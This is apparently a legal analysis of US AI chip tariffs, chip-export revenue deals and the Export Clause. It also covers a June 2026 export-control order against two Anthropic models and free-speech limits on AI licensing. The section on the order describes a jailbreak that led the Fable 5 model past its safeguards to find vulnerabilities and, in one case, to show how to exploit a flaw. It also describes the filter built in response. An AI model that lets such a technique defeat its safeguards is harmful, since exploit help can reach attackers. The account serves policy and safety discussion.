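The current duty is supposed to be the first of two phases. In the second, after trade negotiations, Trump may put "significant" tariffs on semiconductors more broadly and reduce them for companies that invest in American production. He also told Commerce to update him by July 1 on the market for data center chips so that he could decide whether to change the duty. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, found that the government had still not published that update in late August. Commerce may have delivered it privately, since it was meant for Trump.

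The administration was openly discussing wider tariffs by then. They could reach data center servers, laptops and game consoles, according to Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*. *美, 반도체·서버·노트북에 추가 관세 검토* (정, 2026), a South Korean news report, says officials were considering phasing in the tariffs but had not settled the rates or the exemption conditions. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has also said a broad tariff is coming and that companies committed to manufacturing in the United States will be exempt.

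In early December 2026, the wider duty had been threatened but not imposed. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, reports that Trump warned of tariffs as high as 300 percent, depending on the industry, for companies that don't build factories in the United States. The U.S. Trade Representative separately proposed duties of up to 25 percent on South Korean products under Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices. South Korea's two largest chipmakers produce most of the world's memory chips, which accelerators need.

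The best-known estimates of what a wider duty would cost come from its opponents. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, said in June that ending the data center exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. By October, CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) put the cost of tariffs on chips and servers at about $180 billion a year. CCIA's members would pay much of that cost, so they have an interest in a high estimate.

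If imports of processing units continued all year at the pace in Hsiao's figure, a 25 percent duty on all of them would come to about $72 billion. CCIA's October figure is two and a half times that, so it must also include other goods, faster growth in imports or wider economic losses.

### Does Section 232 survive Learning Resources?

Unlike IEEPA, Section 232 has a Supreme Court precedent that supports using it to impose charges on imports. In 1975 President Ford used it to charge license fees on imported oil. Utilities and several states sued, arguing that a power to "adjust" imports allowed quotas but not charges. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Court unanimously upheld the fees. It also rejected a nondelegation challenge, because the president could act only as far as he thought necessary to remove the threat to national security.

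Kavanaugh asked how "adjust the imports" could include a charge if "regulate importation" did not. The majority answered that Section 232 lets the president take whatever action he "deems necessary" to adjust imports, and that a neighboring provision mentions duties. Kavanaugh pointed out that the 1976 Court had relied on neither point, which makes the distinction look somewhat improvised. But the same justices would find it hard to abandon the distinction soon. Roberts listed Section 232 among the laws in which Congress had clearly delegated tariff power, and Kavanaugh named it as one that presidents could still use. No justice suggested overruling *Algonquin*.

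A general legal challenge to Section 232 duties would therefore probably fail. Section 232 also doesn't cap rates, while some other tariff laws cap them at 50 percent or 15 percent. Its main limits are that it requires an investigation and a finding that imports threaten national security.

A challenge to this duty has a better chance, because the majority also refused to extend *Algonquin*. Dong, a lawyer at a legal advocacy group, argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that the duty does not really adjust imports. Trump justified it by the country's dependence on foreign chips, then exempted almost every chip meant for use in the United States. In her view, it applies only to chips that pass through the country on their way to China.

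The government can point to Commerce's finding that AI chip imports threaten security when they do not help build the American technology supply chain. On that view, the exemptions follow from the problem. The 100-megawatt rule also helps the government, because some chips for smaller American data centers may owe the duty. Dong's description of the exemption as covering all U.S. data centers is therefore too broad. Judges are also usually reluctant to second-guess a president's judgment about national security, so the duty is more likely than not to survive this argument.

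The simplest way for a president to turn the duty into something like the model tax would be to remove the exemptions and widen the windows to cover every imported accelerator. *Algonquin* would support such a charge if Commerce's findings did. But Section 232 deals with threats from imports, and a president who said the purpose was to slow AI would have trouble explaining why an accelerator made in Taiwan is dangerous when an identical one made in Arizona is not. The duty also could not apply to the accelerator made in Arizona.

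A later president can also end a Section 232 duty simply by issuing another proclamation, while only Congress can repeal the model tax. Foreign governments can object to chip duties under trade law.

### A share of chip sales to China

The chip duty's connection to China began in August 2025, when Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H20 accelerators there if the company gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December he extended the idea to the more powerful H200, at 25 percent, with similar arrangements for AMD and Intel. On a $30,000 chip, the government's share would be $4,500 at 15 percent and $7,500 at 25 percent.

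Dong argues that the 15 percent deal broke the Export Control Reform Act, which says that "no fee may be charged" in connection with an application for an export license. She also argues that the deal imposed a tax that no statute authorized. An agency may charge for the cost of a service if Congress allows it, but Trump described the payment as something the country should get in return for his permission, not as the cost of reviewing an application.

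Both arguments are strong, and *Learning Resources*, decided three weeks after Dong wrote, strengthened the second. If a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them, a power to license exports is even less likely to include one, because Congress itself cannot tax exports.

For the H200, the government changed how it would collect the money. The chips are made in Taiwan and could go straight to China, but they must first come to the United States for testing by an independent laboratory, and the 25 percent duty is due when they arrive. Dong expects the government to argue that this is an ordinary import duty, separate from the license application, and so not a license fee. She replies that the duty is still the price of getting a license, even though the government collects it at import.

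A court might accept the government's answer on the license fee, since Section 232 authorizes duties. But bringing the chips into the country creates a different legal problem, because they must then leave as American exports.

### What the Export Clause forbids

The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Southern states wanted this protection because their economies depended on exporting crops. The Supreme Court applied the ban strictly in two decisions from the 1990s.

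*United States v. IBM* (1996) concerned a federal tax on insurance bought from foreign companies. IBM had insured products it was shipping from the United States to its subsidiaries abroad. The government asked the Court to uphold the tax because it did not single out exports. The Court refused, reasoning that even a general tax is invalid when it falls on goods in the course of export, and that a tax on insuring the shipment was too close to a tax on the goods themselves.

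In *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998), the government defended a charge of 0.125 percent of the value of cargo passing through American ports as a fee for using the ports. The money went toward maintaining harbors. The justices unanimously held that the charge was a tax when applied to exports, because it depended on the cargo's value. A user fee has to match the service fairly closely, and more valuable cargo doesn't use a harbor more just because it is worth more.

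The chip charge would fail the test for a fee because it depends on a chip's value and the government does not do the testing itself. The government's better argument is that it collects the money when the chips arrive, before any export has begun, and the Constitution allows taxes on imports.

Dong answers that judges should look at how a tax works in practice. The chips come to the United States only because the government requires the detour, and they owe the duty because they are leaving again. Importers can often recover a duty when they export the goods, a refund known as drawback, but Trump's proclamation rules it out for this duty, which supports her argument.

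The result is uncertain. The government will probably win if the Court focuses on when the company pays. If the Court considers why the company pays, the charge looks very much like an export tax, because it applies to an H200 bound for Shanghai but not to the same chip bound for a large data center in Texas.

Unlike the 25 percent duty, the earlier H20 deal has a decent defense against the Export Clause but a poor one against the ban on license fees. H20 chips go directly from Taiwan to China, and some decisions suggest that the clause protects only goods shipped from American soil.

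### Who could sue

The companies that pay have little reason to sue, because they might lose their licenses. Their Chinese customers have little reason to sue either, since most would presumably rather pay an extra 15 or 25 percent than go without the chips.

Anyone else can sue only by showing that the policy causes them a concrete injury that a court can fix. Dong proposes many possible plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, and American buyers who may wait longer for their orders. She argues that Trump granted the licenses because of the payments, so anyone the licenses hurt can challenge the payments.

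That step can be challenged. Suppose an American cloud company loses Chinese customers because those customers can now buy H200s. If a judge struck down only the charge, the government could still allow the sales, and the cheaper chips would leave the cloud company worse off. The company would have to show that the licenses would end along with the charge. Trump's remarks support that claim, but a judge may not want to guess what he would do next.

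States may have a simpler case. Most tax a share of a company's income based on the share of its sales made in the state. If the charge reduced a chipmaker's income by $1 billion, a state with a 5 percent tax and a tenth of the company's sales would lose $5 million. Removing the charge would restore that money even if the licenses stayed in place. The state would still need evidence that the company had absorbed the charge instead of passing it on to buyers.

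The Export Control Reform Act blocks ordinary lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act. Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency plainly violated a specific prohibition, such as the ban on license fees. A company challenging the import duty itself would probably have to sue in the Court of International Trade.

### What the model tax must exempt

The model tax is due at the first U.S. sale or at import, and either can involve an export. Congress should start by exempting any sale in which the seller ships the accelerator directly to a foreign buyer. In *A. G. Spalding & Bros. v. Edwards* (1923), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on baseballs and bats sold for shipment to Venezuela, because handing them to the carrier was already a step in exporting them. A chipmaker that sold 10,000 accelerators abroad in the same way could recover the full $75 million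 in tax.

Imported chips that later leave the country are a closer case. Congress can probably tax them on arrival, but it should refund the tax if the owner exports the chips unused. That would remove the best argument against the H200 duty. The refund matters most if another law forces companies to bring their chips through the United States.

Congress does not need to exempt everything that eventually goes abroad. If a cloud company buys accelerators in Ohio, uses them for three years and then sells them to a buyer in Brazil, the tax fell on the earlier domestic sale, not on the export. The tax does not cover chips that go from Taiwan to a foreign customer without entering the United States.

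A drafting mistake here would be expensive but probably wouldn't void the whole tax. After *U.S. Shoe*, the government could no longer collect the harbor tax on exports, but it kept collecting it on imports. Congress can make the same outcome more likely for the chip tax by adding a severability clause, a provision directing judges to leave the rest of a law in force if they strike down one part.

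## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models: a license requirement without a new act of Congress

A president who wants to license or tax AI without a new act of Congress must find the power in an existing statute. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export control law to require a license before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours. The government withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had decided whether it was legal.

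### From a voluntary framework to a shutdown

The administration had just promised not to license AI. In late May, Trump called off the signing of an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to new models up to 90 days before other partners got them. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied against it overnight, as Lennett reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). On June 2, Trump signed a revised version that cut the period to 30 days. Under it, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

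Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic ten days later, on June 12. It covered Mythos 5, which has strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks and released three days earlier. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's main demand that Anthropic obtain an "individually-validated license" before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

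The requirement also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off every user.

Access came back in stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, in a letter that did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick added that he could reimpose the restrictions if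 Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### How serious was the flaw?

The dispute began with a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon's security researchers reportedly found it, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

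*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's side, as Sacks gave it. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much less alarming technique, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. This turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. But the law firm Steptoe adds in *The Weekly Inference*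 that in one case the model also showed how to exploit a flaw.

Both sides accept that the safeguards had a gap, but they disagree about how much it mattered. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic trained a new filter, which the company said blocks the technique 99.9 percent of the time, and that a federal testing center checked it. Anthropic did this in under three weeks, so a narrower remedy might have been enough in June, though that doesn't settle how dangerous the flaw was.

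The comparison with GPT-5.5 would normally be the most helpful part of Anthropic's account in court. An agency that restricts one company's product but not a rival's similar product usually has to justify the difference, but under export control law it mostly does not have to.

### Is a prompt an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses to export civilian technology with potential military uses. Commerce's export-control bureau, BIS, can impose a requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, a private notice that takes effect immediately and needs no public comment. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the June letter's breadth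 as unprecedented because it covered foreigners of every nationality, wherever they were.

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One is a military intelligence regulation that covers a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that an odd basis for a worldwide ban, which also shut out Canadians. The government would probably cite the risk of diversion, meaning that an adversary could get the model through someone else. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion explains why an order might cover a Canadian customer, but an American customer could pass on the model's answers just as easily.

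The other source is a section of the Act on emerging technologies. It allows interim controls, which can be imposed by informing a company that it needs a license. This helps the government, but the section also describes how agencies should identify such technologies together, with public notice. Two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that an "is informed" letter required no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

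Even if Commerce used the right procedure, it can require a license only for an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco copied Fable's parameters, or weights, Anthropic would in effect have exported them to Canada. An ordinary customer sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, but never receives the parameters.

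The Harvard essay argues that this exchange is not a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't enough to count as a release, because nothing has revealed the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

Commerce's best reply is that foreign users could distill a model, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies do this. The essay responds that experts can partly reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. The analogy is imperfect because distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code. Still, distillation requires an enormous number of questions, so the risk is a better reason for limiting them than for banning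 them all.

Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework "facially plausible". He notes that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable produced instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might therefore be an export. The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick's letter named whole models, not particular answers, and did not identify the controlled items those answers would help anyone build.

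The two essays differ less than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein also doubts that just using a model remotely is an export. He points out that in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The vote is some evidence that existing law doesn't cover such use, although legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt.

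| What Commerce treats as the export | Who needs a license to get it | Strength of the legal argument |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | Foreign employees who handle them | Strong |
| Particular dangerous answers | Foreign users who would receive them | Arguable |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Weak |

A ruling against the broadest theory could therefore leave Commerce with a narrower control that still hurts developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of a laboratory's engineers. They overstate the effect, because the rules don't count foreign-born citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons. A control on parameters would still disrupt work at any company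 that employs researchers on temporary visas.

### The customer that sued

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington. Legion makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada, so even an order that spared American users would have hurt it. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

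Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and issue a preliminary injunction. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and violated the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also relied on the limits in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind the 2025 tariffs, though Lutnick had not cited that law.

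The APA claim faces the same obstacle as a challenge to the chip-export licenses. The Export Control Reform Act exempts "functions exercised under" it from most of the APA, including the sections on public comment and judicial review. A challenger therefore can't use the usual argument that an agency acted arbitrarily, and a judge can't use the APA to postpone or vacate the order.

The exemption also makes *Loper Bright* less useful to a challenger, because the Supreme Court based its rule against deferring to agencies on the APA. Where the APA doesn't apply, a judge is more likely to ask whether Commerce plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute than whether its reading of "release" is the best one.

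Challengers seldom meet that test. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington, whose decisions bind the judge in Legion's case, applied the test to a claim by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on an export blacklist over forced labor. The company argued that the Act did not let Commerce blacklist anyone for human rights abuses. The court refused to suspend the listing because the company was unlikely to show a clear enough violation.

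Legion's best way around the exemption is to argue that it doesn't apply because answering a prompt is not an export, so Commerce was not exercising a function under the Act. But almost anyone who thinks an agency misread a statute could make the same argument, and accepting it would leave the exemption with very little effect. Still, the argument is stronger here than usual because the government was trying to control a whole type of transaction that it had previously left alone.

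Rasser thinks Legion's most important argument is the major questions doctrine. Legion may struggle to win with it, because the foreign-affairs exception that three justices favored in the tariff case fits an export control much better than a license to train a model in Texas.

The exemption does not bar constitutional claims. Anthropic could have argued that Commerce was punishing it for its views. A similar argument persuaded a California judge in the company's separate dispute with the Pentagon, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

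The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and courts normally dismiss a case once the challenged action has ended. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an exporter's case after the State Department ended a policy of refusing its license applications. But in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his case over the No Fly List even though the government had removed his name, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back for the same reasons. Lutnick's warning that he could reimpose the controls gives Legion a similar argument.

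No ruling in Legion's case had been publicly reported as of early December 2026. A win for Legion could stop Commerce from using the same legal theory again, but it would not restore the time Legion lost.

### Approval without a licensing law

OpenAI was about to release its GPT-5.6 models while the controls on Anthropic were in force. On June 26, at the government's request, it released them only to a small group of partners. Steptoe says there were about 20 organizations, all approved by the White House, and quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad release on July 8. In early August it reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June 2 order required, but did not publish it.

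The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. In its view, the administration now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, although Congress never gave it that power. The left-leaning think tank worries that a president could secretly favor a political ally or a company in which his family had invested. The R Street Institute, a free-market group, similarly calls the June 12 order the preclearance regime that Trump had disclaimed.

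That is a fair description of the politics, but the disclaimer would help a developer little in court. It says one section of the June 2 order does not authorize mandatory licensing. Lutnick relied on a different law, and the disclaimer did not take away any power he already had.

Kessler defended the action before the House committee in July. He said the government makes "its own independent assessments" of frontier models and had based the order on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Asked how it could make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He also doubted that more regulation would improve national security. One critic, the Center for American Progress, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

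Kessler's remark about tools supports the critics' claim that the framework is not entirely voluntary. But the framework still differs legally from a license. A developer that ignores it breaks no law, and the threatened export order would restrict only foreign users. A company that could reliably verify its customers' citizenship or residence could keep serving Americans, though it would lose its foreign customers. OpenAI also had no formal order to challenge, because officials had only asked it to wait. Such a request can last a long time without a judge ever considering it.

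### Why a weak order could still bind

Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. Violating export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million. The civil penalty for each violation is up to $300,000 (before adjustments for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If Commerce had counted each of 1,000 foreign customers as one violation, the civil penalties alone could have reached $300 million. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, at a valuation of more than $900 billion, which gave it another strong reason to avoid a long fight with the government.

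Importers who paid the unlawful tariffs could claim refunds, but Anthropic's customers could not, because they had paid the government nothing. The order's effects also outlasted it, because Anthropic's promises about future models remained after Lutnick withdrew the license requirement.

An administration could therefore use a legally doubtful order to delay an AI product for weeks, or to get concessions in return for lifting the order. But such an order would be a poor basis for a permanent licensing system, because officials can withdraw it as quickly as they issued it, and each new use gives a company or its customers another chance to sue. A court might also hold that remote access is not an export, which would end the broadest version of the power.

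The export law would be an even weaker basis for the model license, which applies before training and depends on the number of operations. Lutnick's order depended on what finished models could do and who used them. Suppose an American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in Texas, with a staff of only citizens and permanent residents, and keeps it on its own servers. The model license would cover that run from the start, but the company would export nothing. If foreign engineers worked on the run, Commerce could require a license for their access to the technology, but the company could still train the model without them. Commerce could also try to stop foreigners from using a much smaller model that was unusually good at hacking, even though that model would be exempt from the model license.

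Congress could exempt the model license from the APA, as the Export Control Reform Act does for export controls. That would prevent most claims that the agency had arbitrarily refused an application or changed the compute threshold, and let it act without months of public comment, but it would leave developers with little protection against favoritism or mistakes. A less drastic law could let the agency issue an emergency order immediately, then require written reasons and a quick hearing before a judge. Rasser proposes a 72-hour review before a temporary order and an independently checked written decision within 30 days, with the order lapsing if the agency misses the deadline. Those safeguards would make a bad order easier to overturn, but they could also help the licensing law survive a constitutional challenge, including one based on free speech.

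## Encryption software and newspaper ink: free-speech challenges to a license and to a tax

A clear statute would settle whether Congress had authorized a license or a tax, but either would still have to comply with the First Amendment. A developer could argue that a training license forces it to ask permission to speak, and a chip buyer could argue that the government is taxing a tool of speech. The developer's closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licenses to publish encryption software and judges had to decide whether computer code is speech.

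### Four pages of code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein designed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in fewer than four printed pages of source code, the form of a program that people write and read. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it, the department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license to "export" the paper, the code and a set of instructions in English. Bernstein sued. The department later dropped its claim over the paper, and the Commerce Department took over the licensing in 1996. Under Commerce's rules, posting encryption code on the internet could count as exporting it.

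In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. Fletcher thought this argument would also apply to ordinary speech. Computers would soon respond to spoken commands, she wrote, and that shouldn't let the government license speech.

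The rules were therefore a prior restraint, a government bar on speech before it takes place. Officials judged each application by whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which let them refuse almost anything. They had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

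Judge T.G. Nelson dissented. He accepted that professors discuss source code, but thought nearly everyone else wants it to encrypt messages. The rules covered code on a disk or online but not the same code printed on paper, and Nelson took this as evidence that the government was concerned with what the code did.

Fletcher's opinion isn't binding today. According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit agreed in September 1999 to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the opinion. Commerce relaxed the rules for publicly available source code in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Mark and Scher give a different reason, that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could consider it. The difference matters because a withdrawn opinion doesn't bind even the trial judges in California, where many AI companies are based, though they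 may still find its reasoning persuasive.

The licensing rules also stayed in force for most of the lawsuit. The trial judge blocked them in August 1997, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that she suspended her order two weeks later so the government could appeal.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law, but it did not decide whether licensing encryption software was constitutional. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to publish encryption programs along with his teaching materials. The trial judge ruled against him because, in his view, encryption code was "inherently functional". The Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating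 it. It then sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the relaxed licensing rules. A developer in Ohio or Michigan can rely on *Junger* to show that source code is speech, but not to show that a license is unlawful.

### When the government may require permission

The Supreme Court set out the main rules for licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland admitted that the board would have approved it, but convicted him anyway. The Court reversed the conviction and held that a licensing system for films needs three safeguards:

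- The official must decide within a short, fixed time.
- A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
- The official must go to court to stop the speech, and must prove that the law allows it.

Judges also require clear standards, so that an official can't approve friends and refuse critics.

Courts review a license less strictly when it ignores the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit requirement for large gatherings in city parks without requiring the three *Freedman* procedures. Mark and Scher conclude that a content-neutral AI license would not need them either. They are right about that, but the Court still required standards clear enough for a judge to check the official's decision.

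Some licenses raise no prior-restraint problem. Fletcher discussed building permits. A city could abuse its permit system to stop a hostile newspaper from building a printing plant, but the opportunity would rarely arise, and most permits have nothing to do with speech. Courts therefore wait for evidence of actual abuse instead of striking down the whole system.

The model license looks more like a building permit than a film license, because a weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would need the same approval as a chatbot trained with that many. A developer would answer that most runs of this size produce models that write text, and that the same few companies would need approval much more often than a newspaper builds a new plant.

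In case a judge accepts that answer, Congress could give the agency 60 days to decide, require written reasons, and let the run begin if the agency missed the deadline. Requiring the agency to sue to block each run would be more burdensome, since it would have to prove the dangers of a model that did not exist yet, but this requirement may not be necessary. In a 1990 case about licenses for adult businesses in Dallas, three justices thought the city did not need to sue, because an applicant whose whole business depended on the license had every reason to sue. A developer that had spent $300 million on accelerators would also have a strong reason to sue.

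The safeguards that *Freedman* requires are a reason not to copy the Export Control Reform Act's exemption from ordinary judicial review, because the exemption would remove one of them if the license covered speech.

### Training, weights, access and research

The strength of a free-speech claim depends on what the developer needs permission to do. The model license covers only training, but a broader law could also cover what happens to the finished model or to the research behind it.

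| Activity that needs a license | Strength of the speech claim | Test a court would probably apply |
|---|---|---|
| Running a training computation | Weak | Rational basis, or intermediate scrutiny at most |
| Publishing a model's weights | Moderate | Intermediate scrutiny |
| Offering access to a model | Fairly strong | Intermediate scrutiny, or strict scrutiny if approval depends on what the model says |
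| Publishing research | Very strong | The rule against prior restraints, which the government almost never satisfies |

**Running a training computation.** Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, discuss and teach them. They are probably right, but this would not help a developer much against the model license. The license would let anyone write, publish and criticize a training algorithm, and would only stop a developer from running one for more than 10^26 operations without approval. Similarly, an architect may publish the plans for a skyscraper without having the right to build it.

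The Supreme Court has upheld some restrictions on conduct even when they also stopped speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), it let New York close an adult bookstore that customers were using for prostitution. The First Amendment did not apply because the state was acting against the prostitution.

A developer's best answer is that the government can't avoid the First Amendment by regulating an earlier step in producing speech. A law against running printing presses would restrict speech even if it never mentioned newspapers. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about data on doctors' prescriptions, the Court said that creating and spreading information are both speech. Developers also choose training data and decide what values a model should express. The argument is serious, but it would probably lead only to intermediate scrutiny, because a rule based on the number of operations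 in a training run applies regardless of the model's message.

The government would have a good chance under intermediate scrutiny. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted Congress's prediction that China could misuse the data TikTok collected, without requiring proof that it already had. The government could ask for similar deference about dangerous models. But the justices stressed that their decision was narrow, and they relied on a foreign adversary's control of the company, which would be missing from a case about an American developer.

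The agency's reasons for refusing a license could create a stronger speech claim than the compute threshold does. The agency would be regulating conduct if it refused because the developer's security was too weak to prevent theft, but if it refused because it expected the model to give politically biased answers, it would be censoring a viewpoint and would almost certainly lose in court.

Refusing a license over dangerous knowledge falls somewhere in between. Mark and Scher describe a rule against instructions for biological weapons as closer to a ban on conduct, but they concede that the instructions are still speech and that a court might apply strict scrutiny. They think the government could win even then, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Court let Congress bar Americans from training foreign terrorist groups in law, without proof that an attack was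 imminent.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* shows that a future danger can justify limits on speech, but it has limited value as a precedent for compute licensing. The law applied to people working with groups the government had already designated as foreign terrorist organizations, and the Court said it was not approving limits on independent speech. A developer that trains or releases a model for the general public is not working with such a group.

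Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect publishing a model's weights, because nobody can read trillions of parameters as an argument and engineers do not discuss them one by one. They compare weights to machine-readable object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect in *Bernstein*.

The Ninth Circuit did not go that far. Snuffle was source code, so the court expressed no opinion on object code. The court said that much software is surely not expressive, which helps Mark and Scher, but it did not rule on any particular kind of software.

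Model weights can't lose free-speech protection just because people can't read them, either. A song file is also a long string of numbers that only a machine can use, and a law requiring a license to publish songs would be plainly unconstitutional. The better distinction is that a song file reproduces something a person composed, while weights can produce unlimited answers that nobody has written. A court could therefore treat publishing weights as partly speech and partly the delivery of a machine.

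Another appeals court took that approach in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It held that code can be both expressive and functional, and upheld a ban on posting the program because the ban was aimed at what the program did. The government could make a similar argument about weights, and could add that it can't recall them once people have downloaded copies. The license would still need the *Freedman* safeguards to be legally safe, because the Ninth Circuit objected in *Bernstein* to requiring approval before publication.

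**Offering access to a model.** A license to offer access raises the question of whether a model's answers are speech.

Mark and Scher sensibly argue that a model has no speech rights of its own, but that a person who uses one to write an essay or draw a cartoon is still speaking. Readers have rights too. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing for communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not need to decide whether the foreign authors had any.

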